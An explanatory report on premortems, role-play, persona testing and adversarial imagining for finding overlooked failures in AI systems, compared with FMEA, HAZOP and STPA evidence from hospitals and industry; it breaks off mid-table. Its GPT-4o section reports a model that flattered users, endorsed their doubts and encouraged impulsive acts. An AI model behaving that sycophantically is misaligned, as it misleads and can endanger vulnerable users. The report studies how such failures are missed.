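# Perspective-taking techniques for finding overlooked failures in AI systems

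## What the techniques are and why experts overlook failures

Perspective-taking techniques are structured exercises in which people look for faults in a plan or system from a position other than their own. A team may imagine that its project has already failed, act out the part of a customer, or reason as a thief would. Project managers and interface designers used such exercises before AI developers did, and most of the evidence about them still comes from outside AI.

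The exercises are meant to find failure modes, which are specific ways a system can go wrong, stated concretely enough that somebody can test or watch for them. "The chatbot praises a user for stopping a prescribed medicine" is a failure mode, but "The chatbot might be harmful" is too vague to be one. A failure counts as overlooked when the responsible experts did not list it, or did not act on it, before it occurred or someone else pointed it out. This includes failures that somebody foresaw but nobody prevented.

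### The four families

In a premortem, a leader tells a team to assume that its project has already failed, and each member explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts this with the ordinary critique session, where people ask what might go wrong. Premortems use what psychologists call prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened.

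In stakeholder role-play and viewpoint-based review, people look for failures by taking the position of a stakeholder, meaning anyone who uses, operates or is affected by the system, including people who never chose to use it. Role-play can be done alone, by imagining how another person would see the situation (role thinking), or in a group whose members take different parts and respond to one another (simulated interaction). In viewpoint-based review, each reviewer reads the same design from a different stakeholder's viewpoint, such as the operator's or the customer's, and reports what looks wrong, without acting out a part.

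Persona testing usually needs a running system. A persona is a written description of a particular person, which a tester, or a language model in the tester's place, uses to decide what to type. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model rewrites an existing test prompt as the persona might put it. Some of the personas are specialists in red teaming, which means probing a system with inputs meant to make it misbehave, such as a political strategist. Others are ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor and a stay-at-home mother. Deng, Jha and colleagues argue that earlier automated red teaming worked through fixed lists of risk categories and attack styles and paid little attention to who might be sending the message.

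Adversarial imagining means reasoning about a system from the position of an opponent. The opponent may be a person who wants the system to fail, such as a fraudster with a motive and a budget, or a worst case with no person behind it, in which everything that could go wrong does so at once. Red teaming often follows, because an imagined attack gives testers something specific to try, but adversarial imagining can be done before the system exists.

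All four techniques have a person search for failures from a different perspective. In a premortem, the person imagines being at a later point in time, and in the other three, they imagine being someone else. In standard hazard analysis, analysts keep their own perspective and go methodically through the parts of the system. Changing perspective can help only if the original perspective hid the failure, and people also miss failures for other reasons.

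### Three reasons a failure gets past the experts

In a hypothetical example, a family clinic gives its patients an assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The assistant answers patients' messages, books their appointments, and passes requests for prescription refills to a nurse, who approves or refuses them. It cannot prescribe anything. Its stakeholders include the patients, the relatives who write on their behalf, the receptionist whose calendar it fills, the nurse, the doctors, and a nearby pharmacist who doesn't know it exists. Because the example is hypothetical, we can specify exactly who knew what.

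Suppose some of the clinic's patients share one phone with their whole family, and a reminder about a confidential appointment reaches a patient's father. If nobody on the project knows that families share phones, nobody could have listed this failure, however hard they thought.

A team can also overlook a failure even when one of its members knows the fact that would reveal it. Suppose nobody opens the refill queue between Friday evening and Monday morning. The nurse, who sits in on the planning meetings, knows this, but she assumes the developers know it too, or she mentions it once and the meeting moves on.

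Finally, suppose the developers spend weeks checking whether the assistant's medical answers are accurate. A patient writes to ask for more blood-pressure tablets and adds, in the last line, that her chest has hurt since the morning. The assistant correctly files the message as a refill request but doesn't flag the chest pain. Anyone on the team would have recognised the danger in that message, but no one thought to write it as a test because they were focused on the accuracy of the assistant's answers.

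In his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner asked a related question about large accidents, which was what stops people from using the warnings available to them. *Disaster Incubation* describes his four answers: the information is completely unknown, people note it without appreciating it, they fail to put the pieces together, or they do not pass the bad news up to senior managers. In all but the first case, somebody already held at least part of the warning, so a team that responds to every surprise by hiring more experts may be addressing the less common problem.

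Laboratory research on groups suggests the same thing. In a "hidden profile", as *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) describes it, each member of a team holds a critical clue that the others lack, and the team needs all the clues to see which option is best. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* starts from earlier observations that face-to-face discussion often fails to spread what only one member knows, and proposes that groups may do better when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. The students in that experiment discussed a murder mystery, which can have such an answer, but the question of whether an AI system is ready for release rarely does. If the proposal is right, safety reviews are therefore more likely to miss what only one reviewer knows.

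Klein describes a team that was preparing to give military air-campaign planners a set of advanced algorithms. One member, who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting, said in the premortem that one of the algorithms would not run easily on certain laptops in the field, so users who needed quick results would wait for hours. It then emerged that the algorithm's developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. This is an anecdote from the method's inventor, with no comparison group, but it clearly shows the kind of obstacle he had in mind, since people in the meeting already knew about both the problem and its solution but had not mentioned them.

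The premortem mainly addresses silence. Klein wants to make it safe for knowledgeable dissenters to speak while a plan can still change, and a leader who starts by declaring the project dead removes most of the rudeness of saying it could fail. Role-play and viewpoint-based review address misdirected search. A reviewer who has to read the clinic's design as the nurse arriving on Monday morning will probably ask about the queue. Persona testing has the same aim but uses actual messages, and of the four techniques it seems the most likely to produce the refill request that mentions chest pain in its last line. Adversarial imagining directs the search towards uses the designers never intended, such as a stranger asking the assistant to move someone else's appointment.

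All of these techniques have more difficulty when the team lacks the relevant knowledge. A developer who plays a patient draws on their existing idea of patients, so the role-play won't reveal that some patients share phones. A language model may know things about patients that the team does not, but Deng and colleagues concede that automated personas only approximate real human perspectives. Real patients or nurses can supply missing knowledge when they take the parts, but then a failure may have been found because of who took part, not because of the technique. Finding out which requires comparing the technique with rival methods on recall (the share of failures known from another source that it also found) and unique finds (real failures that the rival methods missed).

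### The fault-tree experiments

Experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978 suggest that misdirected search is not limited to careless or inexperienced people. The three psychologists worked with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of things like nuclear reactors, where they cannot simply count past accidents. The tree in these experiments showed the reasons a car might not start.

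In the experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the full fault tree for a car that won't start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. One group of college students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Each participant imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many fell under each branch shown. The experimenters told participants that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

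Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems", 19.5 per cent under the starting system, 14.4 per cent under ignition and 5.1 per cent under mischief. If those last three branches are removed from the diagram, their shares should be added to "other", raising it to 46.8 per cent. The experimenters repeated the test with professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree, and their answers were the baseline for the 16 who saw a pruned one.

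| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches that remained. Among those whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent. A second study replicated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely. A risk register that omits some failures may therefore also make the system look safer.

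Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but in their data the mechanics did a little better than that. On the same pruned tree, "other" should have gained 39 percentage points among the students but gained only about 6. Among the mechanics, it should have gained 38 but gained between 15 and 16. The groups were small, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but later work found a difference in the same direction. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people with more knowledge of the domain showed less bias but still failed to adjust completely.

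Researchers have disagreed about why people overlook causes that are missing from a fault tree. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) compares three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that causes left off the diagram do not come to mind. The second is ambiguity, meaning that a reader may assign an unlisted cause to a branch that is still there. The third is credibility, meaning that the reader trusts whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. The choice of remedy depends on which explanation applies. A fresh viewpoint might bring absent causes to mind, but someone who trusts a colleague's checklist too much needs a reason to doubt it.

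Participants assigned percentages but were not asked to name what was missing. A mechanic who gave "other" too small a share could very likely have named the ignition at once if asked. The experiments therefore show that people accept a given list as more complete than it is, but not how well they would find missing items if they looked. The possibility that they would do well is encouraging for perspective-taking, which can help only if people have relevant knowledge they aren't using.

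Slovic and colleagues also collected ways that experts had missed routes to disaster. Several involve searching too narrowly. Designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for separate safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. A review that examines each part separately can miss failures like these, even if every part passes.

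### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An AI case shows the same pattern and, largely, the second reason too, the unheeded warning. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company came to release the update.

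The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Developers train such a model partly by reinforcement, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. The company's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

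The model went through four kinds of check before release. Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user. In a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the model. Experienced staff also tried the model themselves, which the company called a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company's written principles for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

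The company then chose to launch because the numbers were good, despite a few people's unease. OpenAI now says this was "the wrong call." By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

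Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had noticed the sycophancy. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate version too eager to validate users and to prolong the conversation. According to three employees, the team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version, and by the article's account the performance figures outweighed the team's concerns.

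If the company's wording is right, the testers had a hunch that nobody developed into a specific failure mode, and a better-aimed search might have done so. If the newspaper's sources are right, the failure mode already had a name and a discussion channel but was not grounds for stopping a launch. The newspaper's version comes from several insiders and is more specific. Either way, the formal tests did not target this failure. Those that could block a launch concentrated on users who meant harm, while the people at risk were well-meaning users in a bad state, asking for advice. OpenAI says that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

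Ignorance explains less, because some of the risks were already known. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested its technology around 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic, a rival developer, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described the restored version as sycophantic.

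Nobody has compared the exercises to see which would have caught all this. A premortem might have led the testers to state their unease more plainly, and a persona of a lonely or delusional user might have produced an example of the harm. But on the newspaper's account, another warning would have met the same favourable metrics as the earlier ones. To find such failures sooner, OpenAI turned to sycophancy tests before deployment and a planned early phase for volunteer users. It also changed how it decides on launches, committing to block them on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good.

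## Measuring what a technique finds, and what standard hazard analysis achieves

To learn whether a premortem has found any failures that the experts would have missed, somebody has to compare its list with another source. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) helped a Danish company design a plant for distilling methanol. They wanted to judge each risk analysis by its completeness, meaning the proportion of all potential sources of risk that it identified. But calculating that proportion requires a full list of the risks, and a company that already had one would not need the analysis.

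### Recall, unique finds, overlap and false alarms

Recall avoids the problem by using a partial list from another source, such as an incident log. If the log contains 40 real failures and a team had listed 30 of them, the team's recall is 30 ÷ 40, or 75 per cent. The calculation omits failures missing from both lists, so a recall figure means little unless the reader knows where the comparison list came from.

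Unique finds matter more than recall to a team that already runs some standard analysis. Suppose a role-play exercise catches only a quarter of the failures in the log, but the standard analysis missed half of those. The exercise is probably still worth running. An exercise with 75 per cent recall adds nothing if the standard analysis found all the same failures.

Overlap measures how far two teams agree when they apply the same technique to the same system. If each team lists 50 failures and 20 appear on both lists, the teams have named 80 different failures, and the overlap is 20 ÷ 80, or 25 per cent. When overlap is low, two teams using different techniques will also produce very different lists, and the difference may have nothing to do with the techniques.

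A false alarm is an entry that turns out not to be a real way for the system to fail. Taylor and colleagues instead tracked discrimination, the proportion of identified potential risks that later proved to be actual ones. They remarked that it is fairly easy to list possible threats, but that confirming them can take considerable extra work. A technique with many false alarms therefore creates more work for whoever has to check them. Red teamers often report attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs that produce a response judged unsafe, but this doesn't measure how many different failures the attacks expose.

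### Why a long list proves little

The number of failures on a list depends heavily on how finely people divide them. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) found that published analyses of radiosurgery, a very precise form of radiation treatment, listed between 86 and 409 failure modes. Real differences between hospitals probably don't explain a nearly fivefold range. The paper's own analysis counted a planner producing a treatment plan that the machine cannot deliver as one failure mode, although several different mistakes could cause it and another team might have listed each one. Similarly, "the assistant books the wrong appointment" could be one entry for the family clinic, or three if the team separates the wrong day, the wrong doctor and the wrong patient.

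The other problem is that anyone can pad a list with remote possibilities, and a language model will list 500 risks if asked to. Neither the number of risks nor the participants' satisfaction measures how many of those risks are real or new.

Planting known faults gives a firmer measure of what a technique finds. Before the review, someone who will not take part puts, say, ten faults into the design or the software, and the organisers count how many the reviewers report. Several teams can be tested on the same ten faults, which makes the comparison fair. But the test measures only how well reviewers find the kinds of fault that the planter can imagine. A developer who has never met a family that shares one phone will not plant a fault that arises from sharing it.

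In a blind expert panel, independent experts judge which findings are real, how serious they are and whether they are new. The organisers first mix the findings from all the techniques and remove every sign of where each came from, so that the experts can't favour a technique they like. It also helps if the experts write their own lists of failures before seeing the findings, because many failures seem obvious once someone has pointed them out. A panel may still reject a real failure because it lies outside the members' experience, which is a problem when the purpose is to find what experts miss.

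Recruiting such a panel can be hard. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, asked 56 hospital staff to comment on a finished analysis of how two antibiotics were prescribed, given and monitored. The panel was not blind, and only three people replied, all consultants. One pointed out failures missing from the analysis, including some in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

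Comparing predictions with later incidents relies least on opinion, because it checks them against what actually happened. However, it is slow, and the record is always incomplete because staff do not report everything and a rare disaster may not happen during the study. If a team predicts a failure and then fixes the cause, the failure never reaches the log and the team gets no credit for predicting it. Taylor and colleagues checked their work against both operating experience and accounts of accidents at similar plants, which are available before a new plant opens.

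### A worked example from radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments have made this sort of comparison unusually often, because many keep good incident logs and also use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each step of a process can fail. In *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (2015), Yang, Cao and colleagues studied the planning of stereotactic body radiation therapy, which aims a few large doses of radiation at a tumour. A group of oncologists, physicists, treatment planners and IT staff listed 63 failure modes. The department's log held 33 near misses (errors that could have caused harm but did not) related to the same process. Together the two sources gave 76 different failures, so 63 + 33 − 76 = 20 must have appeared in both.

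| | In the incident log | Not in the incident log |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed in the FMEA** | 20 | 43 |
| **Not listed in the FMEA** | 13 | unknown |

Yang and colleagues report that the FMEA missed 17 per cent of failure modes, or 13 of 76. The 76 include 43 that only the FMEA group listed, and nobody knows whether those would ever occur. If the group had added another hundred far-fetched entries, the share missed would have fallen to 13 of 176, or about 7 per cent, although the same 13 near misses would still have been absent from its list. Recall leaves out the unconfirmed entries and counts only the 33 things that had actually gone wrong, of which the group had listed 20, or 61 per cent. A department that read only the published figure might expect an FMEA to miss about one failure in six, but this one missed about two in five of those in the log.

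The 13 missed failures, scored in the same way as the rest, were significantly less severe on average than those the group had identified (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in fifty). Taylor and colleagues had proposed a second measure of completeness for this situation, the proportion of the expected loss that an analysis identifies, and the FMEA would probably score higher than 61 per cent on it. But *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract of the study, reports that the incident log rated three of the 13 as severe or critical.

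The 61 per cent may also overstate how well a group could predict the failures of a new system. The log was historical, so people in the department had already lived through these near misses, and some may have drawn on them when they made their list.

### Estimating what neither source saw

The failures that appear in neither source, in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, can't be counted, but a method that ecologists use for animal populations gives a rough estimate of how many there are. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists net some, mark them, put them back and later net a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

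In the radiotherapy example, the FMEA list is the first catch and the log is the second. Call the total number of failure modes N. The FMEA group had "marked" 20 of the 33 failures in the log. If the log is a fair sample of everything that can go wrong, the group should have listed about the same share of the total:

63 ÷ N = 20 ÷ 33, so N = 63 × 33 ÷ 20 ≈ 104.

The two sources together contain 76, which leaves about 28 failure modes that neither of them had picked up.

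This estimate, called capture-recapture, assumes that a failure's place on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. In practice some failures are conspicuous, and both the analysts and the staff who file reports tend to notice those. This increases the overlap between the lists, and because the estimate is calculated by dividing by the overlap, it comes out too low. Suppose the process has 200 failure modes, of which 60 are conspicuous and 140 obscure. The FMEA group lists 48 of the conspicuous ones and 15 of the obscure ones, and the log contains 24 and 9. If the lists are independent within each group, about 19 conspicuous failures and one obscure one will be on both. The totals are then 63 on the FMEA list, 33 in the log and 20 on both, the same as in the study, so the estimate is again 104. But the number of failures missing from both lists would be 124 instead of 28.

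Other errors raise the estimate. If analysts and reporters notice different kinds of failure, their lists overlap less and N rises. Any false alarms among the 43 unconfirmed entries also raise N. The method is best treated as a reminder that both groups missed some failures.

A larger estimate comes from a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops there on the same day, each with its own five participants. One workshop used a healthcare version of FMEA and produced 72 risks. The other used a quicker technique of structured "what if" questions and produced 61. Counting partial matches between the lists as half, the researchers estimated that the service had about 190 risks. The two lists together held roughly 110, so neither workshop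 found the remaining 80 or so.

### How the three standard methods work

A perspective-taking technique has to add to what a team could get from ordinary hazard analysis. FMEA is the most common form of hazard analysis in some fields. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025), 48 of the 62 studies used it.

In an FMEA, a team from several professions chooses a high-risk process and draws it as a sequence of steps. For each step, the members write down how it could fail, why, and with what effect. They score each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team proposes remedies for the failures with the highest numbers. At the step where the clinic's assistant files a refill request, the team might write "files the request under the wrong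 medicine" and score it 8, 3 and 5, for a risk priority number of 120.

Shebl and colleagues explain that this multiplication has no sound basis because the scores are only ranks, so an 8 for severity does not mean twice as much harm as a 4. With severity listed first, a failure scored 3, 8 and 8 has the same risk priority number, 192, as one scored 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point increases the first number to 256 but the second only to 216. People also disagree widely on the scores. *A quantitative assessment of safety measures* reports that when about ten staff separately scored 159 failure modes, the risk priority numbers had a standard deviation of 76 per cent.

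A serious failure can be listed but left without a remedy if its risk priority number is low. At the English cancer centre where Gilmore and Rowbottom worked, the team gave "wrong patient called for treatment" the maximum score for severity but low scores for probability and difficulty of detection. The resulting number was 40, which put the failure 31st out of 36. A department that worked down the list until it ran out of time might never have reached it. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend keeping the three scores side by side, with severity first.

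In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team divides a plant into sections and states what each section is supposed to do, such as deliver a steady flow of liquid into a tank. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words to each intention: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, other than, early and late. Each combination that makes sense becomes a deviation to discuss. For example, "more" liquid in a tank means overfilling, and the team asks what could cause that, what would follow and what already guards against it. If a team applies the method to the messages that reach the clinic's assistant, "as well as" leads them to consider a patient who reports chest pain as well as asking for tablets.

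At the Danish distillation plant, the HAZOP took three people two six-hour days. A secretary kept the meeting to the procedure, and any problem still unsolved after a few minutes' discussion went onto an action sheet and was assigned to a named person. But Taylor and colleagues note that the initial analysis overlooked the need for some safety equipment, which informal checks identified shortly before the plant opened. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (Suokas, 1985) tested HAZOP by having analysts study the same object independently and by comparing the results with other methods and real accidents. One of the main reasons Suokas gives for the omissions is that the search works more like a set of hints than an algorithm. The guide words ensure that someone asks about "more" and "late", but the answers depend on who takes part.

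System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is newer. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) reviews it alongside the older methods for use in digital control systems, and traces it to STAMP, an accident model that treats safety as a problem of control more than of broken parts. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to what, and which information comes back. For each instruction, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe instruction could come about, for example because the controller has an incorrect model of the situation. In the clinic, "file this message as a routine refill" is an unsafe instruction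 whenever the message also describes a symptom that cannot wait until the nurse next opens the queue.

In an FMEA, the team asks how each step can fail, but the step that filed the chest-pain message worked. Unless someone had listed spotting emergencies as a separate step, the team would have no obvious place to record the problem. HAZOP and STPA both include a question that leads towards it, as well as questions that bear on the clinic's other two failures. The HAZOP guide word "late" should lead the team to the queue that nobody opens at weekends. An STPA analyst who asks when sending a reminder would be unsafe might think of someone else reading the phone, even without knowing how common shared phones are.

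Fitting a known failure into a grid is much easier than finding it there beforehand, so this does not show that a real team would have caught any of them. It does show that a fair trial would need to compare persona exercises with a well-run HAZOP. A persona exercise that produces the chest-pain message has done better than an unaided brainstorm, and perhaps an FMEA, but it might not have done better than that HAZOP.

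### How much the standard methods find

Researchers have compared several other analyses with real incidents, and the overall figures are close to that of Yang and colleagues. In 2009, two teams from different hospitals in one English health service trust each ran an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl and colleagues then took 22 relevant incidents from the trust's database for the previous three years and found that the teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them (59 per cent). Seven of the other nine incidents involved doses that patients never received, so neither team had anticipated the most commonly reported failure.

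Gilmore and Rowbottom had a similar experience with radiotherapy for lung cancer. Their team listed 36 failure modes, which accounted for 25 of the 38 incidents reported over two years (66 per cent). Of the 13 unexpected incidents, six were delays, three concerned appointment times, and two were cases where staff had not taken an image when one was due. Gilmore and Rowbottom write that the team had mainly discussed people doing the wrong thing and had paid less attention to things that did not happen or happened late.

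They also suggest that these omissions occur because a team that has to score each failure for physical harm tends to pass over those that mostly cause worry and waiting. If so, the finding that missed failures are less severe is partly circular, since the scale gives little weight to the kind of failure the method tends to leave out. A patient would probably mention delays early on, which is an argument for role-play. But Gilmore and Rowbottom propose a remedy that takes less work, asking at every step what ensures that it happens at all, so role-play would have to do better than an FMEA with that question added.

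These two studies and Yang's used incidents that were already on file. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a list of predicted failures with incidents reported later. The researchers' department in Erlangen, Germany, had already listed 23 failure modes for its standard radiotherapy process when it introduced a new reporting system. Over about 15 months, staff submitted 133 reports relevant to the analysis, of which 91 (68 per cent) matched a failure mode on the list.

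The 68 per cent figure comes from counting reports. The 91 matching reports involved only 11 of the listed failure modes, and 68 of the 91 involved the same one, a healthy organ that staff had left out, mislabelled or outlined wrongly on the scan. From the other 42 reports the department derived 16 failure modes that were not on its list, so the original analysis had covered 11 of 27 failure modes, or 41 per cent. A list can therefore cover most day-to-day incidents and still omit more than half of the failure modes that occur. Even 68 per cent may be too high, because staff filed each report by choosing from buttons for the listed failure modes and one for anything else. In the fault-tree experiments people put too little under "all other problems", and tired radiographers may do the same, although safety officers reviewed the reports afterwards.

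Kornek's results also weaken the reassuring finding about severity. The 16 additions had risk priority numbers no lower than those of the original 23 (p = 0.954). With so few failure modes, the test could have missed a moderate difference, and risk priority numbers are a poor measure. Still, the highest-ranked addition was serious. A clerk who mistypes a patient's date of birth may fail to find the existing record and create a second, so the doctors do not know about earlier radiation.

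Evidence on HAZOP comes mainly from industry. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and took another 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributing causes each of four methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant: HAZOP, FMEA, a method for analysing operators' mistakes and one for analysing management failings. Overall, they judged that the methods would have identified 55 per cent of the causes, including 66 per cent of physical causes, 49 per cent of human causes and 33 per cent of those in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators misreading the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

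These percentages are judgements about hypothetical analyses, made by people who already knew how each accident had happened. They are more likely to be too high than too low. The difference between the percentages for physical and organisational causes is more informative than the total, since the same evaluators judged both kinds of cause.

| Study | Method | Compared with | Share covered | Common omissions |
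|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | FMEA | 33 near misses | 61% | Less severe errors, on average |
| Shebl and colleagues | FMEA, two teams | 22 incidents | 59% | Doses not given |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | FMEA | 38 incidents | 66% | Delays, appointment times |
| Kornek and colleagues | FMEA | 133 later reports | 68% | Errors in treatment planning |
| Suokas and Pyy | Four methods, hypothetically | Causes of 69 incidents | 55% | Management and information |

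The four hospital figures depend on what staff chose to report. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems captured only about 6 per cent of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. Reporting also varies by profession. At Gilmore and Rowbottom's centre, physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports and doctors filed none, so mistakes that only a doctor would notice may be missing from both the forecast and the log. None of the five studies tested STPA.

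Teams have agreed with each other less than the recall figures might suggest. The two antibiotic teams mapped the process in much the same way, but Potts and colleagues report that they had few risks in common and rated the severity of those differently. In the London warfarin service, the FMEA workshop fully matched 17 of the 61 risks from the "what if" workshop and partly matched 11 more. The "what if" group fully identified none of the FMEA group's 12 highest-rated risks and partly identified five. The workshops also had different participants, and one lasted two hours and the other six, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method.

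Teams can agree more closely when they have more in common. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two groups of pharmacists analyse how a hospital in Colombo dispensed medicines. After similar entries were merged, the groups shared 24 failure modes, and another 10 came only from the first group. The pharmacists all worked in one department and had attended the same safety workshop. The same researcher also led every meeting, so some of the agreement may have come from her.

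The warfarin study also shows how the starting diagram can limit a search for hazards. Both workshops worked through a chart of the tasks that the service itself controlled. Earlier investigations had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, for example between the clinic and their family doctor, but neither group discussed these moves much. The FMEA group did ask whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the question because it did not fit the structure of the process, and it never reached the final list. Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

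This is the most promising gap in the evidence for perspective-taking. Somebody playing a patient follows that patient from one organisation to the next and has no reason to stop where the chart ends. A diagram of the clinic assistant's tasks would similarly end when the nurse approves a refill, leaving out the pharmacist who has to fill the prescription. But analysts could also extend the chart, as Potts and colleagues recommend, so a fair comparison would give the standard method a wide enough scope.

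The time an analysis takes may matter as much as its recall. Gilmore and Rowbottom's analysis took 29.5 hours of staff time, nearly half of it the facilitator's, and the longest radiosurgery analysis they cite took 258 hours. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), hospital staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA over six months and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 were not completed because the participants had no time. A quick exercise with mediocre recall could still be useful where there would otherwise be no analysis.

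### Applying the methods to AI

AI developers have less of this kind of analysis to build on. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out how fault trees, FMEA and STPA could be adapted to advanced AI, and describes current practice as fragmented. Published risk scenarios tend to cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually do not follow the whole chain of events from the source of the danger to the harm. Most published risk estimates measure a model's capabilities. Touzet and colleagues treat capability as a source of risk and one input to the calculation, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and against what. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

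Anyone who wants to show that role-play finds new AI failures will therefore often have to commission a thorough hazard analysis for comparison, because none will be available. Without that comparison, a failure may seem new only because nobody had looked for it.

Advanced AI models are also hard to analyse part by part. An engineer can list the ways a valve fails because someone designed the valve to do a known job. Touzet and colleagues point out that advanced AI models do not consist of components that people designed and can interpret one by one. The models come from an optimisation process that adjusts billions of numbers or more. In the clinic, an FMEA could handle the calendar, the refill queue and the nurse's approval much as it handles a hospital process, but it would treat the language model as a single box marked "reads the message and replies". STPA seems better suited to the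 language model, because analysts can use it to identify when an instruction would be unsafe without knowing how the model works. They still have to think of the contexts themselves, and a chatbot's users can write almost anything.

The hospital comparisons include one AI failure. The department in Erlangen was researching the use of a deep-learning model that outlines tumours on scans. On a follow-up scan, the model marked a metastasis that doctors had already treated and brought under control, and anyone who trusted the outline might have irradiated it again. This failure was not among the 23 that the staff had listed in advance. Kornek and colleagues learned of it through the reporting system, added it to the analysis, and recommended double-checking every metastasis the model detects.

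## Running a premortem

A premortem requires very little training and no process diagram or scoring scale. The National Weather Service's short guide, *The Pre-Mortem*, condenses a few pages of Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition* into an exercise that takes about an hour. Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, tried the method shortly after Klein's article appeared in 2007. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, which EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, issued in 2017, reports that sessions there lasted about three hours on average.

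| Step | One-hour version | Three-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Everyone learns the plan beforehand | A senior member presents the plan at the meeting |
| Declared failure | A crystal ball shows a disaster but not its cause | The facilitator describes a ruined project |
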